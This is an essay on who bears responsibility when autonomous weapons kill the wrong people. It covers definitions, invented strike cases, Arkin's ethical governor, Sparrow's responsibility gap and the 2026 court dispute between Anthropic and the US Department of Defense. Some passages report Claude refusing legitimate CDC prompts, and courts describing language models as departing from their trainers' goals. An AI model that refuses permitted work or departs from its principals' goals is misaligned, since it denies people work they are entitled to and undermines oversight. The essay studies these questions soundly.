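# Who Answers for a Killing by an Autonomous Weapon: Operators' Values, Malfunction and Misuse

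## What autonomous weapons are and who is involved in using one

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and uses force against them without further human intervention. Such weapons have existed for decades. The Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries has sold since the 1990s, is a small uncrewed aircraft with an explosive charge. A crew launches it towards an area, but nobody chooses which radar it will attack. It circles until its sensor detects an enemy radar, then dives into the transmitter.

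When an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, the natural question is whether it malfunctioned or someone misused it. Answering that requires knowing what the weapon was supposed to do and who had a say in what it did.

### Two official definitions

The best-known definition comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Whether a weapon fits this definition depends largely on what counts as selecting a target. A person who sends a weapon against one particular formation of tanks has selected the target, but if they send it against any tank of a certain model, the weapon still has to select which tank to attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 version of the directive said "human operator", but the removal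 of "human" matters little because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

A second definition comes from a group of government experts meeting under a UN weapons convention, who agreed on it by consensus in September 2026. Aurel Sari quotes it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). A lethal autonomous weapon system is a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" and "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

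Shortly before the group adopted its report, the chair stated for the record how the group understood this paragraph. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he told delegates that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished, much as the Americans did, between a group of targets that people have selected and a class of targets from which the system selects.

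The two definitions differ in borderline cases. The United States classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if its makers intend it to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A homing missile that finds its target after launch can qualify, provided crews follow tactics that keep everything except the chosen tanks out of the seeker's view. If a crew carelessly fires the same missile at a busy road, it will select its own target, even though it is still officially semi-autonomous.

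### Drones, decision aids and the loop

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, distinguishes drones from autonomous weapons by who selects the targets and fires, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. Drones may navigate by themselves, but people select the targets and fire. The MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed aircraft, has no one on board, but a crew on the ground flies it, chooses the target and releases the missile. The distinction doesn't depend on how far the operator is from the weapon. A Reaper pilot may make every choice from another continent, while a soldier standing next to a Harpy launcher leaves the final choice of target to the weapon.

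A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to people, who then decide whether to use force. For example, the Israeli military's Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other sites for attack, and intelligence officers decide what to do with the proposals. The difference from an autonomous weapon is clear in principle, but Sari explains that it can become unclear in a modern network. One sensor may capture the data, a second system may analyse it and a third may pass the result to a weapon, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. He argues that the UN wording, read literally, could cover a component merely because it is capable of contributing to such a chain.

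Military writers describe the human role in terms of a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. A person is *in* the loop when the weapon cannot attack until that person has chosen or approved the target, as with the Reaper. A person is *on* the loop when the weapon can attack by itself while someone watches with the power to stop it. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, works this way in its automatic mode. A person is *out of* the loop when nobody can step in after launch, as with the original Harpy. The Department of Defense does not use these phrases in its directive, but it counts supervised weapons such as the Phalanx as autonomous even though a person can stop them.

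Supervised guns on ships face a narrow range of targets in a fairly empty setting. The ICRC (2026) warns that the limits on where such weapons may operate and what they may target have begun to loosen, which brings more ordinary traffic within range of their sensors.

### One strike, from design to impact

In an invented case, a defence ministry wants to destroy truck-mounted rocket launchers, which shoot and drive off before artillery can return fire. It orders small winged munitions that circle over open country for half an hour, search with a camera and dive on any launcher they find. Three years later, one of them hits a civilian lorry carrying drilling pipes to a village well, killing the driver and two passengers.

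The ministry, acting for the state, wrote the requirement that fixed the class of targets the weapon would seek. A data supplier then sold the manufacturer forty thousand labelled photographs of vehicles, in which nearly all the civilian lorries had flat or boxed loads. Programmers trained recognition software on the photographs and chose the score above which the munition attacks. A lower threshold would hit more launchers but also more lorries, so in choosing it the programmers made a trade-off between military success and civilian lives, long before anyone knew where the war would be.

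Their work produces what the ICRC (2022) calls a generalised "target profile". After launch, the weapon triggers its own strike when its sensor readings fit the profile. The person who launches it can know the profile thoroughly and still not know which vehicle it will hit or when.

The manufacturer combined the software with an airframe, a camera and a warhead, tested the assembled weapon, and wrote the manual. The manual describes the weapon's operating envelope, meaning the documented targets, places, times and conditions that testing and approval cover. This weapon's envelope covers rocket launchers in open country during daylight, where civilian traffic is rare.

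The next party involved is the approving authority, which in the United States can mean very senior officials. Three officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it before it enters service. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. Before development, the officials must verify, among other things, that the design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to non-targets. Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden missile attack, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires many other states to check whether new weapons are legal.

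During a war, intelligence officers report launchers hidden in a valley. A commander orders a search of a box eight kilometres by five, between ten o'clock and noon. An operator enters the box's coordinates, loads the launcher profile and launches the munition. American rules require senior commanders to use such weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing, certification and operator training, which in practice means keeping them inside the envelope. At 10:40 the lorry turns onto a farm track, and its pipes, stacked at a slant, score above the threshold. The operator may have live video and an abort button at that moment, or a ridge may have cut the signal.

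The enemy had a hand in it too. Its crews hid their launchers among farm traffic because they knew what was looking for them.

### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

Being causally responsible for an outcome only means having contributed to it. Everyone in this story is causally responsible for the three deaths, including the data supplier, the operator, and the dispatcher who sent the pipes that morning, and so is the munition.

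Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. On the usual account, a person deserves blame for a harm only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, that it might happen. The dispatcher clearly does not deserve blame by this standard. Whether the operator does depends on details such as the ridge and the training course. On the master-and-tool view, the munition does not deserve blame either, because an autonomous weapon has no ethics of its own and the people who control it answer for its conduct.

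Legal responsibility is what the law assigns to a person or organization, and it only partly matches blame. Most serious crimes require mens rea, a state of mind such as intent or recklessness, so for those crimes the two usually coincide. But a state may owe reparation for what its forces did even if no individual in it deserves blame, and in many countries a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product without anyone proving carelessness. Conversely, if the data supplier knew that the photographs included too few odd-shaped loads and kept quiet to save the sale, it would deserve blame but may well have broken no criminal law.

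Public argument confuses the three. A minister who tells reporters that "the software was responsible" may mean only that a false match triggered the strike, which could be true, but the audience hears that no person is at fault, which does not follow. Diplomats have tried to prevent this confusion. In *Box V* (2026), a statement to the UN experts on behalf of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, Jennifer Menninger welcomed a draft passage under which responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Such a rule keeps the machine from taking the blame but does not settle which of the people involved should take it.

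### The rules an attack must meet

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to rifles. The ICRC says any use of force in war must follow three of this law's principles.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. They also may not attack fighters who have surrendered or whose wounds have put them out of action. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the civilian harm attackers expect would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate. Precautions put these two rules into practice by requiring attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and to call off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be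 excessive.

All three concern what people expected and what they did about it. Lawyers judge an attack by the information its planners had, or should reasonably have gathered, at the time. The deaths of three civilians in a lorry therefore do not prove a violation, and a strike that hurts nobody may still have been unlawful.

These rules are harder to apply to autonomous weapons because time passes between the last human decision and the explosion. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then goes back to carrying only civilians before the strike arrives. The bus was a military objective because of its use, which can change in minutes, whereas a tank or a military radar is a military objective by nature and stays one. The ICRC therefore wants a rule limiting autonomous weapons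 to objects that are military objectives by nature. Such a rule would help the bus passengers, but it would not have saved the people in the lorry. They died because the munition falsely matched the lorry to its only approved target, a rocket launcher, which was already a military objective by nature.

### Malfunction, misuse and what lies outside them

The same wreck on the same farm track could have several quite different histories.

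An autonomous weapon malfunctions when it departs from its specification while its users keep within the operating envelope. For example, a corroded connector might feed bad position data to a munition's autopilot, so that it strays six kilometres outside its assigned area and finds a lorry there. Misuse includes using a working weapon outside its operating limits, as when an operator launches the munition at dusk over a market road although the manual allows only daylight and open country. The term also covers using a weapon for an unlawful purpose, so a commander who deliberately sent the munition after civilian lorries would be misusing it even in the conditions the manual allows.

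Now suppose that nothing broke and everyone followed the manual. The munition attacked because its training photographs contained no lorries with slanting pipes, so it treats every such lorry as a launcher. This is a design fault, because the weapon worked as its makers intended but its design was wrong for the job. Or suppose the testers knew about the pipes. They had measured one false match for every two hundred civilian lorries that passed the camera, and the approving officials accepted that rate because lorries are rare in open country. If the lorry on the track was one of those false matches, attacking it was a within-tolerance error, which is a wrong engagement of a kind and frequency that people knowingly accepted when they approved the weapon.

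The last category follows from approving any weapon that sometimes errs, though it can look like an excuse. The Department of Defense's directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission. This expressly does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve only by never firing.

Malfunction and misuse do not explain every case in which an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. A malfunctioning weapon departs from its specification, and a person who misuses one usually departs from its envelope, the documented limits on its use. If these documents are mistaken, or allow for a certain number of wrong deaths, the weapon and its users can comply fully and still kill the wrong people. An investigator who has only the two labels will tend to force such a case into one of them, usually by blaming the operator,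 who was closest, or a "glitch" that no engineer can find.

Official language can obscure why a weapon hit the wrong target. The American definition of "failure" covers malfunctions, but also human error, poor interaction between people and machines, coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. A press statement that a weapon "failed" could therefore fit nearly any account of what happened to the lorry, including one in which the enemy had disguised farm vehicles as launchers. More than one account can also be true. The software may have been poor at recognising slanting pipes, and the operator, in a hurry, may also have drawn the search box two kilometres too wide, so that it included the road to the well.

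## The argument that a weapon's ethics are those of its operators

The master-and-tool view is easier to judge when its steps stand apart:

1. An autonomous weapon cannot choose its own ends.
2. People impose its constraints, and people can change them or switch them off.
3. Its conduct therefore expresses the values of the people who control it.
4. Those people therefore answer for what it does.

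Many people reach this view without any philosophy. When the security writer Bruce Schneier posted *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), an extract from a plan for robots that would obey the laws of war, a commenter called averros replied that such robots are "simply elaborate traps" and take their ethics from what their owners intend. Another, Grey Bird, wrote that they would be only as ethical as the people in charge of the programmers. Those people and the owners are different groups and may want different things. The argument's phrase "the people who control it" lumps them together as if they shared one set of values. The lorry strike described earlier involved a ministry, a manufacturer, approving officials, a commander and an operator.

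### Whether a weapon can choose its ends

On Kant's account, only a being that can freely choose how to act can act rightly or wrongly. Some defenders of the master-and-tool view therefore compare the weapon to a supermarket's automatic door. The door opens for a shopper whose arms are full, but nobody thinks the door is polite. A weapon that holds its fire because its camera shows a man with empty hands is much more complicated than the door, but it deserves no more credit, because somebody else decided when it would fire.

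Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, distinguishes acting autonomously from having autonomy. A machine acts autonomously if it works within a framework set by other people, without anyone overseeing each decision. To have autonomy, it would need to examine that framework, including its most basic assumptions, and be able to reject it. Software that learns from examples can reach answers its programmers never considered, which makes it look like a decision-maker. Bellaby still counts it as elaborate automation because it cannot reconsider its purpose, and he calls the weapon "an object of its operator's will".

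One objection is that people may be no freer than machines. If a machine cannot have ethics because its programming was imposed on it, a soldier might not have them either, since he did not choose the genes, upbringing and training that formed his character. Bellaby answers that a soldier can always refuse an order, and that armies expect him to refuse an unjustified one. This answer is weaker than it seems, because a sceptic will say that the refusal also had causes the soldier did not choose, and because engineers can build a machine that refuses orders.

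In *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, a note for the US Army Research Laboratory, St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018) offer a reply that doesn't depend on free will, taken from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In his example, a man called John acts freely and knows right from wrong but cannot care about anything. John would worry us even if his record were spotless. Punishing him might change what he does, but it could not hold him to account in the usual sense, because nothing matters to him. They argue that today's robots are like John.

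They also raise puzzles about which robot to blame. If one robot does wrong, engineers will update every identical copy, including those that have harmed nobody, which is good engineering but strange as justice. One of the three admits to rolling through a stop sign near home, as nearly all the neighbours do. If he hit a child one day, he would rightly blame himself, but it would be unreasonable to blame all the neighbours equally, even though only luck had kept them from doing the same. It is also unclear whether the guilty robot is still the same robot once it has new software.

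The argument about caring is the better one, and it makes the first step of the master-and-tool view fairly secure for the weapons armies use now. But it does not establish the whole view, because a machine with no aims can still produce results that nobody wants, as a calculator with a faulty key does.

### From a value to a line of code

The claim that people impose a weapon's constraints is also mostly right, though imposing one takes several steps. For the rule against attacking someone who surrenders, people first choose the value, in this case by adopting the law. They then translate it into something a sensor can detect, such as raised hands, a dropped rifle or a white cloth. Finally, they write code or label training pictures so that the weapon does not fire when it detects those things.

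Operators' values can be partly lost when engineers turn them into rules for a weapon. A rule might spare anyone who raises both hands, but a man with a broken arm cannot do that, and an enemy who learns the rule can raise his hands, walk up to the weapon and destroy it. Engineers might instead require three seconds of raised hands with no rifle within reach, which prevents this trick but endangers anyone who surrenders slowly. Even if everyone involved sincerely values mercy, the weapon will still kill some people who have given up.

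Constraints of this kind are software, so a person with the right access can loosen them. A commander could switch off the surrender check for one night, whereas soldiers ordered to ignore surrenders might refuse or talk about it afterwards. The override is good evidence for the master-and-tool view, since constraints that someone else can turn off hardly amount to a conscience.

Still, it matters a great deal who can change the weapon's behaviour, and when. An operator in the field can redraw a search box in seconds. Changing the score at which the weapon attacks may require the manufacturer. Getting the recognition software to allow for lorries that sometimes carry slanting pipes takes new photographs, retraining and more tests. Once a munition has flown behind a ridge and lost its signal, nobody can change anything. The operator decides whether and where to send the weapon, but has little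 control over most of what it does there.

### How values get into a weapon

Values enter a weapon by three routes, and different people usually control each of them.

Makers put values into a weapon through design and training, by deciding what counts as a target and how much confidence is required to identify one. They also put in values unintentionally. Bellaby points out that existing data carry the racial and cultural biases of the communities that produced them, and that software can magnify these biases while making them look neutral. He also gives the "signature strike" as an example of a decision that future drones might make by themselves. In these strikes, American forces attacked people whose names they did not know because their behaviour fitted a pattern associated with militants. If programmers build such a pattern into a weapon, whoever wrote the pattern has decided which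 behaviour marks a person as a militant.

Commanders and operators add their own values when they configure the weapon. They set the search area, the operating hours, the list of permitted targets and any adjustable limits on risk to bystanders, so two units with identical weapons can accept very different risks to the same village.

The choice of mission also reflects values. Somebody decides whom to fight, for what purpose, and whether to use this weapon at all. If the purpose is unjust, changing the software's settings cannot make it just.

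Different people make these decisions, often years apart, so the weapon can act in a way that none of them wanted. Suppose an army buys a small armed drone to protect its outposts. The army may lawfully attack enemy fighters, but a camera cannot show whether a man belongs to an armed group, so the programmers need a measurable proxy. They define a "combatant" as any adult-sized person carrying a rifle within a kilometre of recent gunfire. In the war that supplied their test footage, hardly anyone except fighters carried rifles, and 96 of every 100 people the drone picked out were fighters.

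A careful lieutenant then uses the drone in a mountain district where herders carry rifles against wolves and thieves. She reads the manual, keeps the search area away from the villages and chooses the strictest setting. About 30 fighters and 270 armed herders live in the district. One evening the fighters shoot at her outpost and she launches the drone, just as several herders run out with their rifles to bring in the goats. If herders and fighters are equally likely to be near the gunfire, nine out of ten people who fit the drone's profile are civilians. The drone kills two herders. The strict setting doesn't protect them because it only makes the drone more reliable at detecting rifles, and the herders are carrying rifles.

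This killing seems to express nobody's values. The lieutenant and the programmers all wanted to spare civilians. The drone acted on something closer to a belief, that men with rifles are fighters, which was true in one country and false in another. Someone might reply that the army would have tested the drone locally if it had valued the herders more. That may well be fair, and it could make somebody blameworthy. But neglecting people is different from wanting them dead, and an observer can't tell from the drone's behaviour which of the two lay behind it.

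A weapon's makers can also be more humane than its operators. Suppose a manufacturer builds a munition that attacks only parked lorries, only at night, and only when its heat sensor finds nobody within fifty metres. The makers want to cut off an army's fuel without killing its drivers. A commander besieging a town of twenty thousand people buys a stock of them and sends them every night to the depot where relief agencies park lorries full of flour. In six weeks the munitions destroy 140 lorries and the town starves, although none of the attacks injures anyone.

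The law of war forbids starving civilians as a method of fighting, so this is plainly misuse, even though the munition works as designed throughout. Its strikes reflect both the makers' concern for drivers and the commander's cruelty, but a witness to any one strike would notice only the concern.

### When the maker and the user disagree

In both of these invented cases, the maker never learns what the user is doing. In 2026, before any weapon existed, the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, argued in public as maker and user over Anthropic's language model, Claude. The dispute shows how hard it can be to say who the master is, although Claude is not a weapon and the dispute did not concern a killing.

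The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, told the company that the department had other suppliers, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. When Anthropic still refused, he announced that he was having it designated a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

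The government's supporters wanted the government alone to control how the tool was used. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued that a company inside military systems cannot keep "a private veto over lawful operations", and that those most accountable to the public should define the terms of war. Anthropic agreed that the department makes military decisions. It said it based its limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and its main stated objection to use in autonomous weapons was that Claude could not yet do the job reliably. It also said that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". The two sides therefore disagreed partly about values and partly about whether the tool worked.

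The court found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them technically, see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had it. If officers had ignored the contract and put Claude in charge of an armed drone, Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons would not have changed what the drone did, because the contract restrained only the people who signed it.

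Training is different because its effects remain with the model wherever it is used. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem. Although the agency was using the model for legitimate purposes, the model's responses to those prompts followed choices Anthropic had made without such a customer in mind.

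A second court considered this kind of influence on 25 September 2026, when the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the department's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion. Anthropic had said it has no back door or kill switch, but the majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". It did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

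Neither ruling settles the larger dispute. In August, the California court had set aside a separate designation, made under a narrower statute, and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

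These cases concern government purchasing and free speech, and do not decide who would answer for a death. Their facts suggest that "who is the master?" has no single answer for a trained system. The maker shapes the model until delivery. The department then tests it, decides whether to approve it and chooses how to use it, and the maker shapes the next version. Neither has full control at any stage. The model may also act in ways nobody wants. The California court treated it as undisputed that language models can depart from the goals of the people who trained them, and that the danger grows when they act with little supervision. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model is "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Those remarks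 helped the government's case, but they also count against the view that a weapon running such a model would simply carry out the government's will.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin wanted the weapon itself to stop its user from committing a crime. His report *Governing Lethal Behavior* (2007), the plan that Schneier posted, describes a design for robots that would follow the laws of war and "outperform human soldiers in their ethical capacity". Arkin was optimistic because a robot doesn't need to shoot first to save its own life, and it doesn't panic or take revenge.

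The central part of the design is the ethical governor, software that sits between the program that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. The governor checks each proposal against prohibitions drawn from the law of war and against the orders for the mission. The weapon may fire only if no prohibition forbids the attack and at least one order requires it, so a gap in the rules should cause it to miss a target rather than kill a civilian.

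Arkin called these first steps very preliminary, and his list of unsolved problems began with turning treaties and battlefield ethics into a form a machine can use. Distinction and proportionality are the hard parts. Judging whether civilian harm would be excessive requires knowing what destroying the target would gain, which depends on the rest of the war and cannot be seen through a camera. Arkin also suggested that a person could watch the robot's reasoning and step in. Others have proposed that the weapon should request human help with cases it cannot resolve, but recognising those cases takes much of the judgement it lacks. A governor would not have saved the herders either. It would have received a report of armed combatants near recent gunfire and let the drone fire, because it had no rule against attacking combatants.

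Whether Arkin's proposal counts against the master-and-tool view depends on which step of the argument is in question. Arkin does not claim that his robot would be a moral agent. He wrote that "the robot is off the hook regarding responsibility," a line St Amant and colleagues quote with approval. The governor's rules come from outside the robot, as the view requires.

A working governor would nonetheless separate the weapon's conduct from its operator's values. If an officer ordered the robot to shoot prisoners and the governor blocked the shot, the robot would have behaved better than the officer. Its conduct would reflect the values of the people who drafted the Geneva Conventions and the engineers who coded them. Those people could still be called its masters, but none of them would be commanding it.

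The argument then depends on whether people can override the robot. Arkin's plan lets them, and wherever they can overrule a refusal, the operator again makes the final decision. Without an override, an army would be buying a weapon that can disobey. One of Schneier's readers asked in 2008 whether any nation would trust its citizens' lives to such a weapon. Hegseth gave one government's answer early in 2026, when news reports quoted him as saying that the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

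### Guns, dogs, slaves and child soldiers

People who argue about responsibility for autonomous weapons tend to compare them to something more familiar, and the comparison they choose often determines their conclusion.

People who hold the master-and-tool view most often cite the gun. It has no aims and deserves no blame, and the same rifle can defend a village or massacre it. But a rifle fires where somebody points it, so the person who pulls the trigger has also picked the victim. Another of Schneier's readers, pavel, had to write rules on how far his company would go in defence work, and he based the limit on who pulls the trigger. He reasoned that someone who fires a gun he built has to live with the result, but that if he builds a rule-based system that pulls the trigger, "it is actually me who makes ...". He is right that some of the choice has moved from the user to the maker, but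 not all of it has, because a commander still chose to launch the weapon. A land mine is closer to an autonomous weapon than a gun is, because the soldier who lays it does not know who will step on it.

A guard dog chooses whom to bite. Its breeder, trainer and handler all shape its behaviour, much as several groups of people shape a weapon's, but it can still surprise all of them. In many countries the keeper has to pay for a bite even if he did not want it and took care to prevent it. The law holds him liable because he chose to keep a dangerous animal near other people, without supposing that the bite expresses his values. The comparison is weaker on why each does harm. A dog may bite because it is frightened or hungry, whereas a weapon may err because its training photographs included too few odd-shaped loads.

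Aristotle applied the master-and-tool view to a human being when he called the slave a living tool. Under Roman law, if a slave damaged someone's property, the master had to pay for it or hand the slave over to the victim. As with an autonomous weapon, one party gives orders, another has to interpret them while carrying them out, and the party who benefits is liable for the damage. Otherwise the comparison is poor. Enslaved people had ends of their own, so Aristotle's phrase was false of them. Roman courts partly acknowledged this by punishing slaves, unlike tools, for serious crimes. The history is also a reason to be wary of the master-and-tool view, because masters have wrongly called others mere tools when it suited them.

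A child soldier can decide who dies without having the capacity to take the blame for it. An eleven-year-old boy with a rifle makes real choices. He may kill someone his commander wanted alive, or let someone go. Most people would still put most of the blame on the adults who armed him, even for killings the adults never ordered, because it was wrong to give that power to someone unfit to have it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has used the comparison to argue that nobody may be fairly to blame for some killings by machines. But unlike a drone, the boy is himself a victim, and he may grow up to judge what he did.

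### Answering for conduct that mirrors nobody

The dog's keeper and the boy's recruiter both answer for conduct that may not reflect anything they wanted. This suggests that the last step of the master-and-tool view, that people answer for the weapon, does not depend on the step before it. The better accounts of responsibility rest on other grounds.

Bellaby judges responsibility by three tests drawn from law, medicine, engineering and the rules of war: whether a person owed a duty of care, what the person knew or should have known, and how far the person's actions caused the harm. Programmers must build in basic protections even if ordered not to, and a programmer who did careful work bears little responsibility, but always some. Commanders bear much more because they decide whether to deploy the weapon and against whom, and Bellaby places some of the heaviest blame on the politicians who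 made it available. One person's responsibility does not reduce another's, so everyone involved could in theory be fully responsible.

Bellaby is less convincing about the soldier who presses the launch button, whom he calls causally insignificant because refusing would not change what the weapon does on the battlefield. This is hard to reconcile with the importance he gives elsewhere to a soldier's power to refuse. It also assumes that the operator does little more than press the button. An operator who draws the search box and picks the target profile has shaped the outcome, even if a superior ordered the launch.

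St Amant and colleagues test a similar approach on an invented convoy driving from Kuwait into Iraq. A truck with a human driver leads each group of four or five driverless ones. Insurgents in the area are known to stop convoys to ambush them, so the trucks have orders to halt only in an emergency. In a small town a young man steps into the road, and a driverless truck hits him. The three researchers hold accountable anyone who could have foreseen the moral risks in what the truck might do and could have chosen differently. This test does not depend on whose values the truck expressed. If a sudden dust storm blinded the sensors, nobody is to blame for the failure to detect him. If conditions were as expected and the sensors failed anyway, those who set up the operation are accountable, and the designers share accountability if they did not tell the commander about the sensors' limits. People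 who wrote the procedures and the training can be responsible too.

The two accounts disagree about harms that nobody could have predicted or prevented. St Amant and colleagues would hold no one responsible for them. Bellaby insists that the people in charge remain fully responsible for a learning machine's decisions, even though he says they may have no direct control over those decisions and no reasonable chance of predicting them. He knows this is harsh and treats it as a reason not to build such weapons. But if blame requires some control and foresight, as it usually does, saying that people are responsible does not make it fair to blame them.

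The claim that an autonomous weapon has no ethics of its own holds up, at least for today's weapons, and people often answer for what it does. But the weapon's behaviour need not reflect the values of its operator, or of any one person. For example, an investigator who judged operators by their weapons' conduct would condemn the lieutenant who tried to protect the herders and think fairly well of the commander who starved the town.

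## Whether a killing can leave no one morally responsible

When an autonomous weapon kills someone it should not have killed, it may be unfair to blame anyone. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. According to *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate about lethal autonomous weapons systems, Andreas Matthias coined the term for learning machines and Robert Sparrow later applied it to weapons. Sparrow's version is more famous because he concluded that armies should not use such weapons at all.

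### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft with no crew, run by sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers. The soldiers have laid down their weapons and made it clear that they want to surrender. Sparrow rules out any mistake: there is no targeting error or confusion about orders, and the aircraft attacks with full knowledge of the situation. It even has a reason. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or it wants revenge for robots the enemy destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but it is unclear whom a court should try here. The argument runs as follows:

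1. An army may not use a weapon if its killings typically leave nobody who can justly answer for them.
2. It is unjust to blame the programmers for a killing that the weapon itself chose.
3. It is unjust to blame the commander who sent the weapon.
4. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
5. There is no other candidate.
6. An army may therefore not use such weapons.

Step 1 rests on respect for the enemy. Sparrow thinks an army owes the people it kills, at minimum, that someone answers for the decision, and that otherwise it treats them "like vermin". He thinks their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also makes the practical point that nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying the criminals. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that make this the normal result, and he thinks anti-personnel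 mines are wrong partly for that reason.

Not everyone accepts this step. Peter Königs thinks the alarm about responsibility gaps is overdone and puts the burden of proof on those who raise it. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient, discusses Stephen Kershnar's objection that a dying woman may use force to defend other people, even though she will be dead before anyone can hold her to account for a mistake. According to the essay, she could still deserve blame after her death, whereas in Sparrow's case nobody deserves it. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reject the step because people already accept that even well-engineered things sometimes fail without anyone being to blame.

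Sparrow accepts that it is fair to blame the programmers if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle anyway takes on the responsibility. More importantly for him, a weapon that learns from experience may make choices its programmers could neither predict nor control. He compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

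Armies usually prefer to blame the commander, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target, because whoever ordered the shot accepted that risk. Sparrow agrees that this may be fair if the weapon is merely unpredictable. But if the weapon chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence its actions without determining them, and he would be punished for a decision he did not make.

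Blaming the machine fails for a different reason. Sparrow argues that blaming someone means treating them as a fit subject for punishment, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. An army could lock a robot up, dock its wages or destroy it, but hearing that the robot had been denied oil for its gears would not comfort a victim's family. The robot would have to suffer in a way that moved people, so that they would feel they had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a human soldier.

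Critics call these three failures Sparrow's trilemma. The weapon is like a child soldier, independent enough that blaming its commander is unfair but unable to bear the blame itself. The army wrongs the people it killed if it blames nobody, but blaming the commander anyway would wrong the commander.

### Control and knowledge

Steps 2 and 3 depend on the two usual conditions for blame, which are control and knowledge. Both go back to Aristotle, who held, as Hellström explains in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, that a voluntary action must originate in the agent and that the agent must be aware of what he is doing. If an attacker pushes someone off a balcony onto a passer-by, the person who was pushed has no control over the fall. A nurse who injects poison from a vial that a stranger mislabelled has control but doesn't know that the vial contains poison.

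Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), applied these conditions to machines. He holds that the operator of an ordinary machine answers for the results if it works as the manufacturer specified, because the operator could learn from the manual what to expect and so had control. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer answers. A man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is to blame. Sometimes nobody is to blame, as when a technician on Earth steers a vehicle into a hole on Mars because a sandstorm hid the hole and his signals took twenty minutes to arrive. Society then bears the loss.

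A machine that learns does not fit this rule. Suppose the Mars vehicle photographs the ground, records how easy each stretch was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. It then drives into a hole. The operator did not send it there. The programmers wrote a sensible program that worked correctly, but the vehicle's choice depended on what it had recorded since landing. Matthias adds that a machine can't learn by trial and error without making errors, so its makers have to permit some. He thinks society needs such machines and will have to deal with the gap in responsibility somehow, whereas Sparrow thinks armies should not use the weapons.

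Matthias's rule for ordinary machines is too simple for the lorry strike described earlier. The munition met its specification, so the operator would be to blame under the rule, even though the fault lay in the training photographs.

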